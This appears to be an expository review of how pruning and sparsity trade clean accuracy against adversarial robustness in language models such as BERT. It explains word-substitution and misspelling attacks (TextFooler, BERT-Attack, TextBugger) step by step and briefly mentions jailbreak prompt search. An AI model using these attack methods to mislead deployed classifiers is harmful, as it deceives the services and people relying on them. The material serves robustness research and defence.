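# Sparsity, accuracy and robustness in language models

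## What is traded: sparsity, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A text classifier from 2019 has about a hundred million weights, and large chat models have hundreds of billions. Sparsity is the share of weights, or of the units and activations computed from them, that are zero or removed, so at 30% sparsity, 70% remain. Engineers make models sparse mainly to save memory, time and energy. Pruning means removing weights or larger parts of the model, and the dense model is the original with nothing removed.

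Pruning can lower a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs while making it either easier or harder for an attacker to mislead by altering the input. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, define robustness broadly, as steady and correct behaviour despite typing errors, rephrased questions, unfamiliar data and deliberate attack. Most experiments on sparsity measured robustness more narrowly, as whether a classifier still gives the right label after an attacker has reworded a sentence. They usually tested BERT, a model that Google released in 2018.

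### The parts of a transformer

BERT and nearly all later language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel, each mixing information from other tokens into the current token's vector. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately, expanding its vector into a larger set of hidden units, or neurons, and projecting it back to its original size. One of the targets in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) is the base version of BERT, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million weights.

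Recent models use a gated feed-forward block, which Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, write as

$$y = \big(\sigma(xW_g) \odot xW_u\big)\,W_d .$$

Here $x$ is a token's vector, $W_g$ and $W_u$ expand it, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $W_d$ projects back. If $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, a neuron with a negative gate value contributes nothing for that token. This is called activation sparsity. All the weights stay in storage, but each input determines which of them affect the output. Cetin and colleagues drove more than 99% of activations to zero, with negligible effect on downstream tasks, by adding a mild penalty on activation size during training. Feed-forward blocks hold over two-thirds of the parameters in larger models and account for over 80% of the arithmetic, so they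 are the natural place to look for savings. A mixture of experts applies the same idea to larger units. It has many feed-forward subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

Pruning, by contrast, removes weights for every input. It replaces the weight matrix $W$ with $M \odot W$, where $M$ is a mask of zeros and ones with the same shape as $W$. Unstructured pruning can put the zeros anywhere, including in the embedding table. A common rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Structured pruning removes whole heads, neurons or layers. To remove one neuron from the gated block, for example, an engineer deletes one column each of $W_g$ and $W_u$ and the matching row of $W_d$, which leaves three smaller matrices. A compromise called 2:4 sparsity keeps two of every four neighbouring weights.

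### When zeros save storage and time

Multiplying by zero takes a chip as long as multiplying by any other number, unless the software skips it. *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026) explains that skipping zeros requires the hardware, the storage format and the kernel (the low-level routine that does the multiplication) to suit the pattern of zeros. Structured pruning meets this condition easily because it leaves a smaller dense model, and *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) credits it with direct speed-ups on ordinary hardware. However, according to *SpenseGPT* (2026), structured methods are more prone to accuracy drops than unstructured ones when there is no further training.

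Unstructured pruning, by contrast, spares accuracy, but the file must now record where the surviving weights sit. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) lists this overhead among the method's main drawbacks. In *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that at 50% sparsity, the positions can take as much room as the weights in a traditional format, which cancels the saving. A map with one bit per position takes much less space. With 16-bit weights, a half-empty matrix then needs 9 bits per original weight instead of 16, but the graphics processor has to spend time decoding the map. Lu and colleagues report that no sparse kernel before theirs beat dense multiplication at this level of sparsity. Theirs does so by repacking most of the surviving weights into the 2:4 pattern, for which recent Nvidia chips have dedicated circuits.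 Ordinary processors benefit from sparsity more readily. In *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025), a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model ran 1.8 times as fast at 50% sparsity and 3.3 times as fast at 80%, using an engine built for sparse models.

In the same work, Lu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on a 7-billion-weight Llama model pruned with a method called Wanda. The dense model scored 5.47. With unstructured pruning, the score rose to 7.79 at 50% sparsity, 15.3 at 60% and 214.9 at 70%, by which point the model was close to useless. The 2:4 pattern, which is also 50% sparse, scored 11.6, so the pattern matters as well as the percentage. Small models tolerate high sparsity much better, so a percentage that was harmless in a BERT experiment may ruin a chat model.

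### Attacks that alter a sentence

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library that later benchmarks rely on, breaks any attack on text into four parts: a goal, such as a wrong label; constraints on what may change; a transformation that proposes changes; and a search method that picks among them. In its example, a BERT classifier rates the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "Perfect" is replaced with "Spotless", the classifier rates the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

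TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, found that replacement. It needs only the classifier's confidence scores, not its weights. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far confidence in the correct label falls. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and discards any that have a different part of speech or that, according to a separate sentence encoder, change the sentence's meaning too much. If any remaining candidates flip the label, the attack keeps the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers confidence the most and moves to the next word.

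On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, this cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words. On AG News, short news items in four topics, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5%, with 22% of the words changed. Most of the drop on AG News depended on the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 80.8%.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words in a similar way, but masks them instead of deleting them. To find replacements, it feeds the whole sentence into BERT and takes the most probable words at the chosen position. These fit the context but need not be dictionary synonyms. In the actor sentence, the replacement might be "Great" or "Fine". BERT's predictions also include antonyms, so the attack filters these out in sentiment tasks. It reduced accuracy on IMDB to 11.4% with 454 queries to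 the classifier per review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler.

Some successful attacks change a model's classification using text that people also find hard to label. Li and colleagues asked people to label original and altered texts. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, human accuracy dropped from 90% on the original texts to 70% on the altered ones. They attribute this drop to words shared between the two sentences. On film reviews, human accuracy dropped less, from 91% to 85%.

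*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack of the same name that adds misspellings. For each important word, it tries five changes and keeps the most damaging one. "Foolish" can become "f oolish" (a space), "folish" (a deletion), "fooilsh" (a swap), "fo0lish" (a look-alike character) or "silly" (a neighbouring word). People can easily read "Perfcet performance by the actor", but many older classifiers looked words up in a fixed dictionary and treated every misspelling as the same unknown word. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so it receives a misspelling as a string of unfamiliar fragments. Against Amazon's commercial sentiment service, the attack succeeded on every IMDB review it was tried on, changing 1.2% of the words.

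Unlike an attack that flips a label, a jailbreak makes a chat model produce an answer it was trained to refuse. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes the attacker as searching through candidate prompts until one works.

### The measures

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared defences using four measures that most of the field uses. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker tries to change the answer. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. Query count is the average number of times the attacker has to run the model, so a higher count means the attack takes more computation.

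Take 1,000 test sentences. A classifier labels 920 of them correctly, and 50 of those survive the attack. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{920}{1000} = 92\%, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{50}{1000} = 5\%,$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{920-50}{920} \approx 94.6\%.$$

The denominator of the last fraction is 920 because the model got the other 80 sentences wrong before the attack. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) also excludes such sentences, as does *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021), which explains that a model's ordinary mistakes would otherwise obscure the measure of its robustness.

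Suppose that after pruning, a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 90 of those answers stay correct under attack. Its clean accuracy has fallen from 92% to 90%, while its accuracy under attack has risen from 5% to 9%. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model will be attacked.

Definitions vary. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports an "adversarial accuracy" equal to 100 minus the attack success rate. With the success rate calculated as above, the first classifier would score 5.4% instead of 5%, a trivial difference. But a weak model with 600 correct answers, 300 of which stay correct under attack, would score 50% instead of 30%.

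These numbers also depend on the limits set for the attacker. On AG News, Li and colleagues allowed changes to at most 30% of the words, 50 candidate synonyms per word, and total queries of up to 50 times the sentence length, or about 2,200 for an average item. Under those limits, plain BERT kept 19.1% accuracy against TextFooler, compared with the 12.5% that Jin and colleagues had measured, so results from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

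### Training against the attacker

The standard defence is adversarial training, which exposes the model to altered inputs while it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

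The inner part simulates the attack. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, it searches an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ for the change $\delta$ that maximizes the loss $L$ (the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer). The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data $\mathcal{D}$. Some later pruning methods use the same objective to choose the mask, and the resulting pruned networks are called robust tickets.

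Mądry and colleagues worked with images, where an attacker can shift a pixel by a tiny amount. Text has no such small steps, since nothing lies halfway between "perfect" and "spotless". Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, therefore add the change to the word embeddings, which are continuous. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right).$$

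At each step the method computes the gradient $g$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves $\delta$ a distance $\alpha$ in that direction. If $\delta$ has left the ball of radius $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back into the ball. The resulting vectors usually don't match any real word, which makes this attacker stronger in one sense than any that must write text.

Ordinary training needs one forward and backward pass through the network per update, but PGD training needs a full forward and backward pass for each of its $K$ steps. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the backward pass for $\delta$ also yields the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation, and that standard PGD training discards most of these gradients. FreeLB (for "free large-batch") averages them over all $K$ steps and then updates the weights once, as if it had trained on a batch $K$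 times larger. This saves computation relative to PGD, but FreeLB still makes $K$ passes, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it takes considerably more computation than ordinary training.

Adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy on images by as much as 10% to 15%, but it raised accuracy on text. FreeLB increased BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. Li and colleagues later tested how well models trained this way withstand actual changes to words. They also tested FreeLB++, a variant that removes the limit $\epsilon$ and runs the search for more steps. The table gives their results in per cent, with accuracy under attack in the last three columns.

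| Data and training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, plain BERT | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 23.5 |
| AG News, PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 26.7 |
| AG News, FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 32.9 |
| AG News, FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 55.9 |
| IMDB, plain BERT | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| IMDB, PGD | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 | 18.9 |
| IMDB, FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 | 22.9 |
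| IMDB, FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 | 42.9 |

Every defended model in the table is dense, and none lost clean accuracy. Plain BERT is therefore a weak baseline for judging how well a pruned BERT withstands TextFooler, and a dense model trained with FreeLB is a fairer one. Even the best defended model gets about half of the attacked sentences wrong.

There is also a reason to expect pruning to make a network less robust, which is that pruning reduces its capacity. In their image experiments, Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify only clean inputs.

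## Why removing weights can raise or lower robustness

Pruning can lower robustness by reducing a network's capacity. But a weight that carries a signal from the input towards the answer also carries whatever an attacker adds to that signal, so a network with fewer weights may amplify an attack less. Both effects appear in a classifier small enough to work out by hand.

### A linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each input coordinate $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. If the correct label is $y$, the margin is $y\,w\cdot x$, and the answer is right when the margin is positive. Now let an attacker move every coordinate by at most $e$. A shift of $\delta_i$ changes the margin by $y\,w_i\delta_i$. The worst shift has the full size $e$ and the opposite sign to $y\,w_i$, and it costs $e|w_i|$. The attacker can choose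 each shift separately, so the costs add up:

$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le e}\; y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) \;=\; y\,w\cdot x \;-\; e\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Take $w = (2, 1, 0.5, -0.5)$, $x = (1, 1.5, 0.2, 0.2)$, $y = +1$ and $e = 1$, and remove the smallest weights first.

| Weights kept | Margin before attack | Worst loss | Margin after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0.5, −0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 2, 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
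| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Robustness rises and then falls as weights are removed. Under attack, coordinate $i$ contributes $|w_i|\,(y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,x_i - e)$ to the margin, which is positive only if its evidence for the right answer exceeds $e$, the amount the attacker can erase. The four contributions here are 0, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.6. Removing the last two therefore raises robustness, but removing the weight of 1 lowers it because that coordinate is the only one with a positive contribution. Magnitude pruning removes that weight anyway because it ignores the inputs.

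The result also depends on the attacker. If the shifts can add up to at most $e$, the best attack shifts only the input with the largest weight, which lowers the margin by $e\max_i|w_i|$. In the example, the margin after this attack is 1.5 for the dense classifier and for the one without the two small weights, but 0 when only the largest weight is left. Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weight until the end, so it never reduces how much this attack can lower the margin.

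An attacker who edits a few words in an email is closer to this second case. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) tested spam filters that checked for the presence of 200 terms, while an attacker added or removed a few. The most robust filter was trained with a penalty on its largest weight, which spreads the weight evenly over many terms and leaves few zeros. Also penalizing the sum of absolute weights gave a much sparser filter that was still reasonably secure. Word substitution against BERT falls between the two cases, because it changes only a few tokens but can change all 768 numbers in each token's vector.

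### Deep networks

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, extended the linear argument to networks with many layers. Their main quantity is the local Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast an output can change as the input moves around a given point. If $g_{\hat y}$ is the score of the predicted class and $g_k$ the score of a rival, then no change $\delta$ within that neighbourhood can alter the answer as long as

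$$\|\delta\| \;\le\; \min_{k\ne\hat y}\frac{g_{\hat y}(x)-g_k(x)}{L_k}.$$

Here $L_k$ is the constant for the difference between the two scores. Guo and colleagues proved that if each weight in layer $j$ is removed at random with probability $\alpha_j$, the expected value of $L_k$ is at most $c\,(1-\eta)$, where $c$ is a constant and $\eta$ increases with every $\alpha_j$. This upper bound on sensitivity therefore falls as sparsity increases.

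This is weaker support for pruning than it may seem. A lower upper bound on $L_k$ need not mean a lower $L_k$, and pruning can also shrink the score gap in the numerator, as it did in the last row of the table. The term $\eta$ comes from the probability that the whole last hidden layer is inactive. In a wide network, that probability is tiny until very few weights remain. The theorem gives the direction of the effect but little information about its size at ordinary sparsity.

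Guo and colleagues experimented only on image classifiers and found the same rise and fall as in the linear example. When they pruned the classifiers in rounds, retraining after each, robustness improved up to a threshold and then dropped. They also made activations sparse with a penalty during training. In a small network for handwritten digits, accuracy under a one-step attack rose from 28.6% with 45% of the activations at zero to 39.9% with 76% at zero, then fell to 21.0% with 95% at zero. Clean accuracy stayed between 98.0% and 98.3%, so a developer who measured only clean accuracy would have missed the drop in robustness.

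They also found that a pruned model can appear more robust than its dense original by one measure and less robust by another. With 98% of its weights removed, one digit classifier's accuracy under the one-step attack, which limits the change to each pixel, rose from 26.6% to 38.2%. But the average distance that another attack had to move an image to change its label, measured over all pixels together, fell from 1.39 to 1.11.

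Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, try to reconcile this evidence with the finding of Mądry and colleagues that robust networks need capacity. They argue that moderate pruning helps by lowering the Lipschitz constant, until a different quantity takes over. The condition number $\kappa$ of a weight matrix is its largest stretching factor divided by its smallest. For a layer that computes $y = Wx$, a change $\delta x$ in the input produces a change $\delta y$ with

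$$\frac{\|\delta y\|}{\|y\|} \;\le\; \kappa(W)\,\frac{\|\delta x\|}{\|x\|}.$$

Heavy pruning can leave whole rows or columns empty, which makes the smallest stretching factor zero and $\kappa$ infinite. If most of the evidence in an input lies in a direction that is stretched by zero, only a faint signal remains, and a small change in another direction can outweigh it. This can happen even though the empty direction does not itself amplify the attack. The linear classifier lost evidence in the same way when its second coordinate was removed.

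Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on images, adding a penalty meant to keep $\kappa$ low during adversarial training. Between 90% and 95% sparsity, accuracy under a strong combined attack fell from 49.9% to 45.6% without the penalty, but only from 54.1% to 53.5% with it. Because the penalty acts on the overall size of the weights, it also lowers the Lipschitz ceiling, so the comparison cannot show which of the two mattered. They also report that their method's accuracy under PGD rose from 68.7% at 0% sparsity to 72.8% at 90%. However, their main results give 57.6% for the same network, data and attack at 90% sparsity, so the size of that rise is uncertain.

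Capacity during training may matter more than capacity afterwards. In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) trained large image networks adversarially, pruned them and trained them adversarially again. On Tiny-ImageNet, removing 90% of a network's weights raised its accuracy under attack from 14.4% to 17.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 42%. On the easier CIFAR-10 images, the same treatment lowered accuracy under attack from 49.4% to 47.1%. Pruned networks that kept their trained weights were more robust than networks of the same shape that started from random ones. Pruning may also help by limiting overfitting. Adversarially trained dense networks are much more robust on their training images than on new ones, and *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that sparsity narrows this gap. If this explains the benefit, pruning should help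 most where the gap is widest.

Robustness also depends on how the remaining weight is spread across neurons. Four neurons with one weight of 1 each have the same overall size, measured as the root of the sum of squares, as one neuron with a single weight of 2. If an attacker can shift each input by $e$, each of the four neurons moves by $e$, but the single neuron moves by $2e$. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a network so that a few neurons dominate, which makes the rest easy to remove, also makes the network sensitive to input changes in particular directions. In the paper's image experiments, robustness fell as this concentration increased, even under adversarial training. These results differ from those of Guo and colleagues partly because Barsbey and colleagues compare networks whose weights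 have the same overall size, whereas plain pruning can reduce that size.

### Shortcuts and lost knowledge in language models

None of these explanations is about language, and apart from the spam filters, the evidence for them comes from images. Two other hypotheses are about what a language model has learned.

The first explanation is that pruned models rely on shortcuts. A shortcut is a surface pattern that usually goes with the right label, such as a negation that signals contradiction or two sentences that share most of their words. Storing one strong pattern takes less capacity than storing the many weaker cues that correct it, so pruning may destroy those cues first. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) supports this explanation by showing that pruned BERT models lose more accuracy on examples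 where shortcuts fail. However, the same pattern would appear if those examples were simply harder, so that any damage to the model affected them first. The shortcut explanation predicts more specifically that attacks should need fewer word changes to mislead a pruned model, with the extra failures concentrated on edits to shortcut words.

The other hypothesis is that pruning erases knowledge from pre-training, when a model learns from large amounts of general text before it is trained for a task. In *Towards Robust Pruning*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2023) propose that a language model's robustness is proportional to how much of this knowledge it holds, and they build a pruning method on that idea. Losing this knowledge could make a model more vulnerable to synonym swaps. A few thousand film reviews may contain "perfect" many times but never "spotless". BERT can still treat the two words alike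 because both appeared in similar contexts in its pre-training text. The weights behind that similarity do little for clean accuracy on the reviews, so a pruning rule based only on the reviews may remove them. TextFooler would then find more synonyms that flip the label, even though clean accuracy had not changed.

### Superposition

Superposition concerns how a network arranges what it represents. Researchers often model a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. It can hold more features if their directions overlap, and this packing is superposition. In a plane, for example, three directions can sit 120 degrees apart. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, reading feature $j$ from the activations $h$ gives

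$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 100 features each overlap the target by 0.1, raising each one by 0.05 raises the target by 0.5. The calculation is the same as in the linear case, with the overlaps in place of the small weights.

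In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that the adversarial vulnerability of very small networks closely followed the number of features per dimension, though they hesitated to extend the result to real models. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) gave a toy classifier as many dimensions as classes, which let it keep the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When the classifier had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded and closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps between classes. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

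Making a model more robust can also reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, showed that adversarial training does this in toy models and found indirect signs of the same effect in an image classifier. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, investigated why, using a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. At four frequencies of feature activation, the adversarially trained network dropped more features than the ordinary one, shrinking their directions to almost nothing. This left fewer features to share the 20 dimensions, so the network had less superposition.

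Elimadi then planted 30 strong features, scaled up by 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled down to 0.2. The weak features imitated patterns that are useful on clean data but easy for an attacker to overwrite. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every setting. The ordinary network dropped none at the two settings where features were rarest.

The experiment's design made this striking match likely. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1, while no weak feature could exceed 0.2. Losing a strong feature also adds about 900 times as much squared error as losing a weak one. Elimadi acknowledges that the planted features only approximate the robust and non-robust features of a real classifier. Elimadi also left out settings at which both kinds of training dropped most features or none.

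These studies varied the training, the data or the width of a layer without pruning anything, so we can only infer what they imply for pruning. A mask that removes fragile features altogether should reduce interference and raise robustness, but one that removes neurons while the network still represents as many features should increase interference. The second case would fit the harm that Barsbey and colleagues found when a few neurons dominate.

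### Telling the explanations apart

Almost all of these accounts can explain why a pruned model does worse under attack, so a useful experiment has to change one cause at a time. For the Lipschitz account, researchers could measure the score gap and the local sensitivity on each input before and after pruning. If two pruned models have the same ratio of gap to sensitivity but differ in their robustness to word substitution, the ratio does not fully explain robustness.

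The effects of capacity and superposition are harder to separate. Stevinson and colleagues kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, which steadily lowered robustness, but more classes also make the task harder for a network of the same size. In a more informative experiment, they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. Applying a similar constraint to a pruned text classifier, without changing the number of weights, would test whether overlap between directions lowers robustness.

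The two language hypotheses differ in which attacks should become easier and how the model could be repaired. If pruning increases reliance on shortcuts, misspelling a shortcut word should be about as effective an attack as replacing it with a synonym, and retraining on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong label should help. If pruning erases knowledge of synonyms, the damage should be greatest for words that are common in general text but absent from the task's training data. Further pre-training on unlabelled text, with the pruning mask held fixed, should restore robustness even if clean accuracy does not change.

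## What pruning for accuracy alone does to robustness

Engineers usually choose which weights to remove based only on clean accuracy. Models pruned this way show how sparsity affects robustness when engineers don't try to preserve it. They also serve as baselines for pruning methods that account for attacks.

### Magnitude pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis

Research on sparse networks goes back to the 1980s, according to *Ten Lessons We Have Learned in the New "Sparseland"* (2023), and magnitude pruning remains the usual starting point. In the one-shot version, an engineer fine-tunes a pre-trained model such as BERT, training it further on labelled examples of one task, then removes the weights closest to zero and fine-tunes the rest to compensate.

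Iterative magnitude pruning reaches the target in several rounds. If each round removes 20% of the weights that are left, sparsity after $n$ rounds is $1-0.8^n$, or 20%, 36%, 48.8% and 59% after the first four rounds and 89% after ten. Every round needs another training run. Gradual magnitude pruning is cheaper because it removes weights during a single run. A common schedule sets the sparsity at time $t$ of a pruning period of length $T$ to

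$$s(t) = s_{\text{end}} + (s_{\text{start}}-s_{\text{end}})\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)^3,$$

which removes many weights early and few near the end.

In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin used iterative pruning to find subnetworks that can learn on their own. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity May Cry*, apply their procedure to language models:

1. Record the starting weights $\theta_0$.
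2. Train the network and mask the smallest 20% of the weights still in place.
3. Return the surviving weights to their values in $\theta_0$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is sparse enough, then train $m\odot\theta_0$, where $m$ is the final mask.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense network contains a subnetwork that can reach about the dense network's accuracy when trained alone from the starting weights, $\theta_0$. Each subnetwork is like a lottery ticket, and a few have lucky starting weights. With BERT, $\theta_0$ is the pre-trained weights, so a ticket starts from weights already trained on language instead of random numbers. Finding and training a ticket doesn't involve altered inputs, so a ticket that matches the dense model's clean accuracy may be more or less robust than the dense model.

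### The cost in clean accuracy

*Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* (Kuznedelev, Kurtic et al., 2023) summarizes the usual results on standard benchmarks, including BERT on GLUE. Models can lose about 1% of their accuracy at sparsities below 90%. Accuracy falls rapidly between 90% and 95%, and drastically above that.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the standard benchmarks were too easy. Of 100 recent papers on sparse networks, 79 tested only one task, usually image classification. Their own benchmark covers commonsense questions, arithmetic, translation and proteins. Its hardest task is CommonsenseQA, a set of questions with five possible answers each. For this task, they pruned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with 355 million weights. Before pruning, it scored 77.3%. Several methods kept that accuracy at 20% sparsity, but accuracy dropped at 36%,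 and at 59% every method did no better than guessing. On two easier sets of questions, lottery tickets and gradual pruning lost only 3% to 10% at 59% sparsity.

The lowest sparsity at which Liu and colleagues report a failure is 5%. Removing that share of a protein model's weights cut its accuracy at recognizing heat-stable proteins from 94.7% to 92.2%. However, the dataset has only 1,965 proteins, so even if a fifth of them were used for testing, the drop would amount to about ten more misclassified proteins.

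One-shot, iterative and gradual pruning removed almost the same share of each layer, although the resulting models' accuracy differed by up to 42.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that all three methods remove nearly the same ones. If so, the methods differ mainly in how they train the remaining weights.

Kurtic, Hoefler and Alistarh (2023) argued in *How to Prune Your Language Model* that the training recipe had caused most of the failures. One of their three changes was to keep the embedding table and the final classifier dense. In RoBERTa-large, the embeddings hold 14.5% of the weights but need almost no arithmetic, because the model only looks them up. Pruning them brought no speed-up even at 98% sparsity.

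They also trained for longer and started the pruning schedule at 70% sparsity instead of 0%. With a 97% target, the network is then 94% sparse halfway through instead of 85%, so it has more time to adapt to having few weights. On SQuAD, a question-answering task, this raised BERT's score at 97% sparsity from 77.2 to 79.1.

The third change was to tune distillation, in which a smaller or pruned model is trained to match the probabilities that the original model assigns to each answer. The original often puts nearly all the probability on one answer, so its probabilities add little to the correct labels. Kurtic and colleagues therefore divided the original's scores by a "temperature" of 5.5 before converting them to probabilities, which spreads the probabilities more evenly. This raised the SQuAD score at 97% sparsity to 81.0, from 77.3 with a temperature of 1.

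The table compares their recipe with an earlier one for gradual magnitude pruning of BERT. The MNLI task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the QQP task is to determine whether two questions mean the same thing. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Sparsity and recipe | SQuAD (F1) | MNLI (%) | QQP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 88.5 | 84.5 | 91.1 |
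| 90%, earlier, 10 epochs | 80.1 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| 90%, improved, 10 epochs | 86.7 | 81.9 | 90.6 |
| 90%, improved, 30 epochs | 87.9 | 82.7 | 90.8 |
| 97%, earlier, 10 epochs | 59.6 | 69.4 | 72.4 |
| 97%, improved, 10 epochs | 81.3 | 79.1 | 89.7 |
| 97%, improved, 30 epochs | 85.4 | 80.9 | 90.6 |

These percentages leave out the embeddings, so 90% sparsity removes about 70% of BERT's total weights and about 77% of RoBERTa-large's. That is still far above the 59% at which every method in the original benchmark did no better than chance, and Kurtic and colleagues report stable results on CommonsenseQA at up to 90%. Liu and colleagues had also tried a stronger recipe, which left accuracy about 10% short of the dense model at 60% to 80% sparsity and required nine times as much fine-tuning. Pruning can therefore work on hard tasks, but it needs much more training than the dense model did.

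Poor training could also make a pruned model look fragile. In experiments on images, Kuznedelev and colleagues found that sparse models trained with recipes meant for dense models behave like undertrained dense models and spread their probability over several answers. This usually narrows the gap between the top two scores, which makes it easier for an attacker to close. An experiment that prunes a model and trains it briefly may therefore measure the effects of both short training and sparsity.

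### Pruning, distillation and quantization under attack

In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared several ways to shrink the same BERT model and attacked each compressed model with TextFooler. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and pruned it by removing 45% of its attention heads. They also tested distilled models with 6 layers instead of 12, and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model, here to 8 bits, while quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so the model can adapt.

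| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BERT | 84.5 | 8.1 | 89.6 |
| 45% of heads removed | 80.9 | 9.1 | 90.5 |
| Heads removed, then fine-tuned | 83.2 | 7.2 | 83.2 |
| Heads removed, then distilled | 84.2 | 8.3 | 90.5 |
| DistilBERT, 6 layers | 82.4 | 5.9 | 80.8 |
| First 6 layers, fine-tuned | 81.1 | 4.4 | 78.0 |
| 8-bit, post-training | 80.7 | 40.2 | 91.6 |
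| 8-bit, then fine-tuned | 82.9 | 7.1 | 84.5 |
| 8-bit, quantization-aware | 83.4 | 6.8 | 82.7 |

Pruning raised accuracy under attack by one point and lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. Fine-tuning the pruned model recovered most of the clean accuracy but left the model less robust than the dense one. Distilling the original model into the pruned one recovered nearly all the clean accuracy and kept the pruned model about as robust as the dense one. All these differences are small, since TextFooler attacks succeeded on most inputs for each of these models.

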